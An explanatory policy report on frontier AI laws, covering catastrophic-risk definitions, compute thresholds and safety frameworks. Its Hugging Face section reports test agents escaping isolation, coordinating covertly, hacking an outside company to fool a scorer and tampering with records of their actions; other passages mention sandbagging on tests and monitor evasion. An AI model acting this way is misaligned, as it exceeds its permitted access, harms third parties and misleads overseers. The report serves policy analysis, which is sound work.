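# Legal obligations for frontier AI: which would reduce catastrophic risk, and how fast laws can deliver them

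## What disasters are these laws meant to prevent, and how can a legal duty prevent them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models also work as agents, which are given a task and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and choose and carry out the steps themselves. Laws on frontier AI place duties on the companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, to make it less likely that a model contributes to a disaster. Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by the amount of computing power used to train them.

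California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws meant to prevent AI disasters. The US Congress had passed none by early December 2026, although voters, members of both parties and the heads of some AI companies were by then asking for limits. Proposals range from a duty to publish a safety plan to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most intelligent humans. Some would burden developers far more than others, and it isn't obvious that the more burdensome ones would prevent more disasters. Comparing them requires a fairly exact idea of the disasters they are meant to prevent.

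### The routes to catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July and that Congress has not passed, contains a definition precise enough to work with. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident also has to come about in one of three ways:

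- The model gives someone help, of a kind not publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

To stop people from using a model to build weapons, its developer has to deny them dangerous help. This involves testing what the model can do, training it to refuse, and guarding its weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Autonomous harm and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, so the precautions have to come earlier, in how the developer trains the model, what the model can access during tests, and who monitors it.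 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends on such choices, including whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A legal duty can require developers to do so even when they are unwilling.

The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Falling share prices do not count as lost property. The single-incident rule probably matters most, since it limits the definition to sudden, large events. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage would do $10 billion in total, but none of them would qualify. Slow harms such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power are excluded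 for the same reason, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts serious economic disruption among AI's main risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company. The test required agents to break into pieces of software to retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, and they ran under fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products do. The agents responsible for most of what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible.

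Agents stuck on those tasks found ways around the isolation. They left messages for one another in a shared internal system, pooled what they learned and reached the internet. Between July 10 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why. Their three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging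 Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI later found that the attack had not helped them, because the scorer never ran the check they were trying to beat.

The attack did little harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Amodei calls the economic damage "minimal" and notes that the attack hurt no one. The harm fell below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophe. However, the attack involved two of the three routes to catastrophe in the Act,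 an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, which makes it a near miss of the kind the bill is about.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion a day later. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed.

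METR had already documented similar incidents in May 2026, with 44 cases across four companies of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, as The Decoder reported. Those were easier to ignore than the July attack, which had an outside victim and which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot". Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the incident, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a subcommittee he oversees was investigating, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In September the lead sponsors of state frontier AI laws repeated the phrase "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier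 AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than those in the July test, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by the head of a competitor, and reduced safeguards and near-impossible tasks made the July test unusually likely to go wrong. But Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, so the near miss is hard to blame entirely on carelessness at one company.

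### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how likely AI risks were to cause different levels of harm over the next five years. Each expert assessed only risks within their own field, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

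They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks were as follows.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
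| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. Mitigation reduced that number to five, and no risk fell below 5%.

These numbers are alarming, but there are several reasons to treat them with caution. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. That death threshold is 20,000 times the FRONTIER Act's, so the percentages are not estimates of the events the bill describes. The panelists were risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds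 than people with a proven forecasting record did. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some risks more than once.

The mitigation column needs the most careful reading because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigated future in one short sentence, and each expert may have pictured different policies. The fall from about 21% to 12% suggests that experts expect ordinary effort to remove a bit less than half of the worst risks. The researchers did not ask them which laws would achieve this.

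### What a duty has to do

Researchers cannot run the ideal test of a duty, which would compare the number of disasters in places with and without it. No AI disaster on the Act's scale is on record, the state laws are very new, and developers offer largely the same models everywhere, so there is no clean comparison group.

Waiting for more evidence would not help much either. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% in any five-year period and a law cuts it to 10%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 64% without the law and 81% with it. Ten such years would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked, and a catastrophe might happen before the evidence became strong.

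So the case for any duty has to rest on near misses, what companies do once a duty binds them, experience in other industries, and whether the duty could plausibly interrupt the chain of events leading to a disaster. Five questions cover most of the ways a duty could fail to interrupt that chain, and the July incident shows why each one matters.

1. Does the duty reach the dangerous activity? OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, inside the company's own tests. A duty that starts when a model goes on sale would have missed them entirely.
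2. Does it reveal the danger to someone who can judge it? OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May, and the people in charge of the July response did not understand their significance. A reporting duty also has a built-in weakness: a company cannot report what its own monitoring failed to notice.
3. Does it give someone the power to act? *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes an "enforcement gap" among its routes to disaster, in which a violation is visible but nobody has the authority to impose consequences. AI reporting rules without a power to pause are one of the examples there.
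4. Does it leave time to act? The agents regained internet access on July 8 and had administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems by July 12. An official order that takes three weeks to prepare is useless against that, though it might work well against a model that is still months from release. Stolen weights are worse, because nobody can recall a copy.
5. Does it resist evasion? Companies can read a definition narrowly or do the minimum. Models are now a second source of evasion: the July agents tampered with records of their own actions to mislead the scorer, and an inspector who relied on such records could be misled too.

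A duty can fail one of these five questions and still be worth having. Incident reports don't prevent disasters by themselves, but a regulator with the power to stop a model needs them. The questions also don't cover a rule's drawbacks, which have to be weighed separately. A rule might pass all five and still delay useful medicine or give an advantage to a less careful rival.

### Which measures experts favour

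*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on whether 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk, from attacks with weapons of mass destruction to discrimination. The three measures with the most support were reporting incidents and sharing security information (70% to 91% agreed it would work, depending on the risk), risk assessments before release (70% to 86%), and outside audits before release (62% to 87%). For red lines set by a third party, which would trigger an immediate halt if crossed, 51% to 78% agreed.

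That survey is now two years old. The experts were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. These generous assumptions are also the ones most in doubt. Only about 8% of the panel came from industry.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report less hopeful findings in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from RAND, a US research organization. They asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of measures over three rounds. The experts considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They placed mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may carry out which activities among the least promising. Over the three rounds, they grew more sceptical about the feasibility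 of most categories.

The two panels reached different conclusions about audits, but they were answering different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether an audit would reduce risk if done properly. The RAND panel also considered whether each measure was feasible and desirable, and it thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. It is consistent to believe that good audits would work and that Congress won't require them. Disclosure did well in both studies, which is some evidence in its favor. Neither ranking accounts for the July 2026 attack or the political reaction to it, because even the RAND panel, whose study was published later, met in January and February 2025.

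Expert support for a measure is a poor guide to whether it will become law. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, that the most demanding state bills had stalled, while modest bills that mirror what the industry already does had passed.

### The main laws and proposals

Anthropic supported all three state laws below, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation.

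- California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, their written plans for handling catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act puts similar planning and reporting duties on large developers.
- Illinois's SB 315 (2026) is the newest of the three state laws.
- The EU AI Act (2024) regulates AI broadly and has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks.
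- The FRONTIER Act would add federal safety frameworks, yearly compliance audits and, for the very largest developers, assessments by government-licensed private bodies.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
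- Amodei's November 2026 principles call for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace of progress overall.

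## Which models and companies should the duties cover?

A legal duty does nothing about a model that falls outside the law's definitions. Most frontier AI laws set a threshold for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model). They also use the developer's revenue or spending to decide how many duties it has.

### How to count the operations

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

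training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations.

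Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters on each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the Llama total. The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, comes later and must be counted separately. California's SB 53 includes it in the total (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), as does the FRONTIER Act.

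Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so duties can begin before the model exists. Compute is also hard to hide, since it shows up in chip purchases and electricity bills. And for years, more compute reliably produced more capable models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on this pattern just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Computation a model uses to answer users does not count toward a training threshold.

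### What the laws cover

| Law | Compute threshold | Company test for the fuller duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10²⁶ | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |

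The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower than the American ones, so a model like Llama 3.1 exceeds only the EU threshold. The EU rule is also more flexible. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

In California, a developer that makes less than $500 million needs no safety framework and can publish a less demanding report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

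Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte. The bill has three tiers, and each one adds to the duties of the tier below, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control; obey emergency orders |
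| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months |

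The middle tier could include companies that California's fuller duties miss. A company that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a federal framework and audit, but would fall far below California's revenue threshold.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A research company that spent $12 billion on AI in three years and earned only $40 million would be in the bottom tier, with no framework, audit or IVO required, however capable its models were. King would move a company up if it passed either test. That seems right, since a company's sales are a poor measure of how dangerous its unreleased models are.

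### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, as Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). So most of the year's new Claude models would not be frontier models under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act.

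Anthropic itself would probably be a frontier developer. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶, which is consistent with the word "most". The FRONTIER Act applies the label, with no expiry date, to any company that "has trained" such a model, so one large model is enough to keep a developer covered, although its tier can change with its finances.

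This helps less than it seems to, because nearly all the duties attach to frontier models, and a developer's smaller models don't become frontier models by association. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, from a very large developer, the U.S. House of Representatives text works out as follows:

- **Report at release:** none, unless the developer volunteers one.
- **Incident reports:** none. Every kind of critical safety incident in the bill involves a frontier model. If the research model behind the Hugging Face attack took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would not have had to report the escape.
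- **Emergency orders:** unavailable, except that an order against a larger model normally extends to models made by modifying its weights.
- **Safety framework and compliance audit:** the framework has to cover "each frontier model", so a developer could leave the smaller one out. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed the framework.
- **IVO assessment:** some indirect coverage. An IVO examines company-wide governance and monitoring, which smaller models may share, but the standard it applies concerns the risks of frontier models.

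A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ would have none of these duties.

The gap is likely to grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capabilities falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, capabilities that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, falling below even the EU threshold in about 15 months. The FRONTIER Act gives developers at least a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks. By then, matching the weakest model covered on the day of enactment might take only a sixth of the threshold compute.

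Despite these figures, a fixed threshold might keep catching each company's largest model for years, because developers can use efficiency gains to build stronger models instead of cheaper ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with about 10²⁷ operations. But the threshold might miss smaller models that can do what last year's largest could, including any ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

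The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to fix, because the agency could raise the compute threshold by rule but only Congress could lower it. Yet the bill also requires the agency to set the threshold where it captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, and efficiency gains are mainly a reason to lower it. King calls for letting the agency adjust the threshold in either direction, which may be the easiest improvement to make to the bill.

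### Capability tests

King also suggests that a model should count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department, whatever its training compute. This targets what the model can do, which is what lawmakers care about.

But the measure has to track capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better prediction. According to Kaplan's data, reported in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit based on loss would have caught GPT-4.5 first, though it was the weaker model.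 Reinforcement learning had made o3 much more capable without improving its loss.

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability indexes and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A combined index also stays useful longer than a single test. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, individual benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing between models within one to three years, as the best models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

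Capability tests can also understate what a model can do, because a developer that tests its own model gains from a low score, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately score lower. The tests also need a model to test, so they can't trigger duties before training begins. They therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. The threshold could determine which models need testing, and the results could determine which ones need strict safeguards.

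### Company-level triggers

A law could instead cover every general-purpose model from any company that spends enough on AI. This is attractive because most of the money spent developing a cutting-edge model appears to go to things other than the final training run, such as experiments, data and staff. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Developing a cutting-edge model costs billions, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and only five companies had been able to spend that much.

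Total spending is therefore harder to shrink than the compute behind any one model. Accountants already track it, and efficiency gains are less likely to push a leading developer below a spending threshold than below a compute threshold. A spending threshold would also cover unreleased research models of every size. The FRONTIER Act already counts spending by a company's affiliates, which makes it harder for the company to avoid a tier by splitting up.

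Its main drawback is paperwork for harmless models, since a large company may train dozens of small ones for tasks like translation. A low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, could exclude most of those. A test based only on spending would also miss a small company that copied a dangerous capability cheaply, so the law would still need a compute or capability test for developers below the spending threshold.

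### Yearly resets

Lawmakers could also have the threshold change every year. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions annually and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Delay matters because early choices tend to last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, includes the choice of which companies to cover among those that will shape California's approach for years.

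Two aims for resetting the threshold are plausible. It should rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, but fall with efficiency gains if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. Under the second aim, a sixfold yearly gain would mean a drop from 10²⁶ operations to about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A training run of that size costs about $1 million, so the law would apply to universities and many startups.

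Whether the threshold should rise with the frontier depends on how quickly defences improve. A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks matters less once companies have used that model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and detection systems, take much longer to build. A rising threshold is therefore easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

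### Open-weight and foreign models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for these open-weight models. Releasing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a report. But nobody can recall the copies, as with stolen weights, so almost all the protection has to come before release.

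The bill is unclear about people who modify an open-weight model. Its compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (additional training to change a model's behaviour). A startup that lightly fine-tuned a published model might therefore count as the developer of a new frontier model. Under a narrower reading, someone who removed the safeguards from a frontier model and republished it would have no duties. Lawmakers could avoid both results by covering only modifications that add substantial compute or remove safeguards.

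The agency could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so the bill's text gives supporters of open-weight models little reason to fear that a regulator will lower them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early critic who accepted that the act would not kill open source but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds. Thezvi replies more broadly that no law can deal with catastrophic risk while letting anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. This seems correct for models with dangerous capabilities, though most open-weight models are far from having them.

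Foreign developers are formally covered if they operate in American commerce, but a company with no American offices or assets could ignore a fine. Many might also fall below the threshold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that delay cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6. A Chinese developer with equally good methods could then use about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to match an American model that took 10²⁶.

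### The case for sparing small firms

Sacks argues for narrow coverage. In October 2026 he attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. In November he added that compliance costs would give better-funded laboratories an advantage. A regulator with few technical staff also has reason to focus on a small number of companies.

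He has a point about startups, since 10²⁵ operations cost $14 million to $21 million at the chip prices above, which a well-funded startup can afford. Kaplan's disclosure weakens his claim that the threshold is about 100 times below leading models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were either below the threshold or less than ten times above it.

Lawmakers can also protect small firms without a high compute threshold, by making the expensive duties depend on company size. If the FRONTIER Act's threshold were 10²⁵, a startup that had spent $20 million on one model would have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need an audit or an IVO. The maximum fine of $1 million a day might concern the startup more than these duties, and Congress could scale the fine to revenue.

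The case for exempting small firms also depends on their being unable to build dangerous models, which may change. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation. If the sixfold estimate holds, capabilities that cost up to $210 million in computing in 2026 will cost $4 million to $6 million in 2028.

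## Do published safety plans change what developers do?

Laws that cover large developers usually require them to write a safety framework. Companies were writing these before any law required them. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and twelve companies had one by late 2025. Because the requirement makes a voluntary practice mandatory, its value depends heavily on what companies put in their frameworks.

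### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built from if-then rules: if a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed, and it works like this:

1. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
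2. Staff test each new model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, they can do slower checks, such as bringing in human experts.
3. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards are, the framework tells it to "halt further development".
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision. A committee of the board oversees such decisions, and the board can reverse them.

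OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in California's SB 53 is much lower, at 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with smaller harms, but a company could follow such a plan faithfully and still give little attention to many of the disasters the law covers.

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

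### From a test result to a release

The Critical threshold for cyberattacks first affected OpenAI's work in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model still in development, had performed so well in tests that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

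By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was on hold. It had expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical. The model had built a working attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra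 never did.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

This is probably the best evidence that a published plan can change what a developer does. A threshold that OpenAI had written down over a year earlier helped to delay an important product and led to expensive new safeguards. But OpenAI gave both the threshold and the Hugging Face incident, which had happened only weeks before, as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had also originally set the threshold voluntarily, so the episode is better evidence for the value of having a plan than for the value of a law requiring one.

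It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its plan. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards, but OpenAI kept working on parts of Astra under stricter controls. Those controls may have been the required safeguards, in which case it did not need to halt. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, and OpenAI announced no new version in its September posts on Astra.

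The framework also doesn't specify whether a 91.5% refusal rate is good enough. It only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic had already argued in April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that without a stated level of assurance the plan "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic, by contrast, said that August that its own models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, but each was judging itself against a standard it had written.

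### Publishing a plan, following it, and meeting a minimum standard

A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to follow it, or to make it meet a minimum standard. The main laws and the federal bill all include some version of the first two duties and differ most on the third.

| Law or bill | Publish a plan | Follow the plan | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes | A list of topics; developers choose their own thresholds |
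| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes | Similar to California's |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an independent audit | Similar to California's |
| EU code of practice | Developers give it to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if they sign the code | Specified risk-management criteria |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | A list of topics, plus minimum requirements set by regulation |

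The three state laws are similar in scope, and the main difference in the Illinois law is the audit, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. California also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in their published model reports and to keep a state agency informed about the risks of internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

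Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would make large developers "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework would have to explain, among other things, how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. But section 4 alone doesn't require the thresholds to be sensible, so a developer could comply even if it set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

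Section 3 of the bill is meant to address this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for every topic on the list. Good regulations could solve most of the problem. However, section 4 does not require developers to meet those minimum requirements, and its fines are for violations of section 4. Congress should explicitly tie the duties and fines in section 4 to the requirements issued under section 3.

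A developer could easily change its plan, since it would have 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish a justification. It could apparently raise a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Requiring the justification before the change takes effect would prevent this and add little burden.

### How much the plans promise

A duty to follow a safety plan does little if the plan is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% meant that the framework did not mention it, and 100% meant that the framework was exemplary.

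Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more just by copying others.

It isn't surprising that a young industry does badly by the standards of nuclear power. The particular gaps are more worrying:

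- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check.
- Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet.
- The median score on safeguards against loss of control was 6%. This is the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack.
- Most companies used phrases like "may consider" when describing whether they would pause development.
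- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The frameworks did better on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Companies seem more willing to describe how they will decide than to say what level of risk would stop them.

The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a short document. Stelling and colleagues also didn't judge whether the promised processes would work. Still, the text is the right thing to score if a law enforces the text of a plan. One possible conflict of interest is that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

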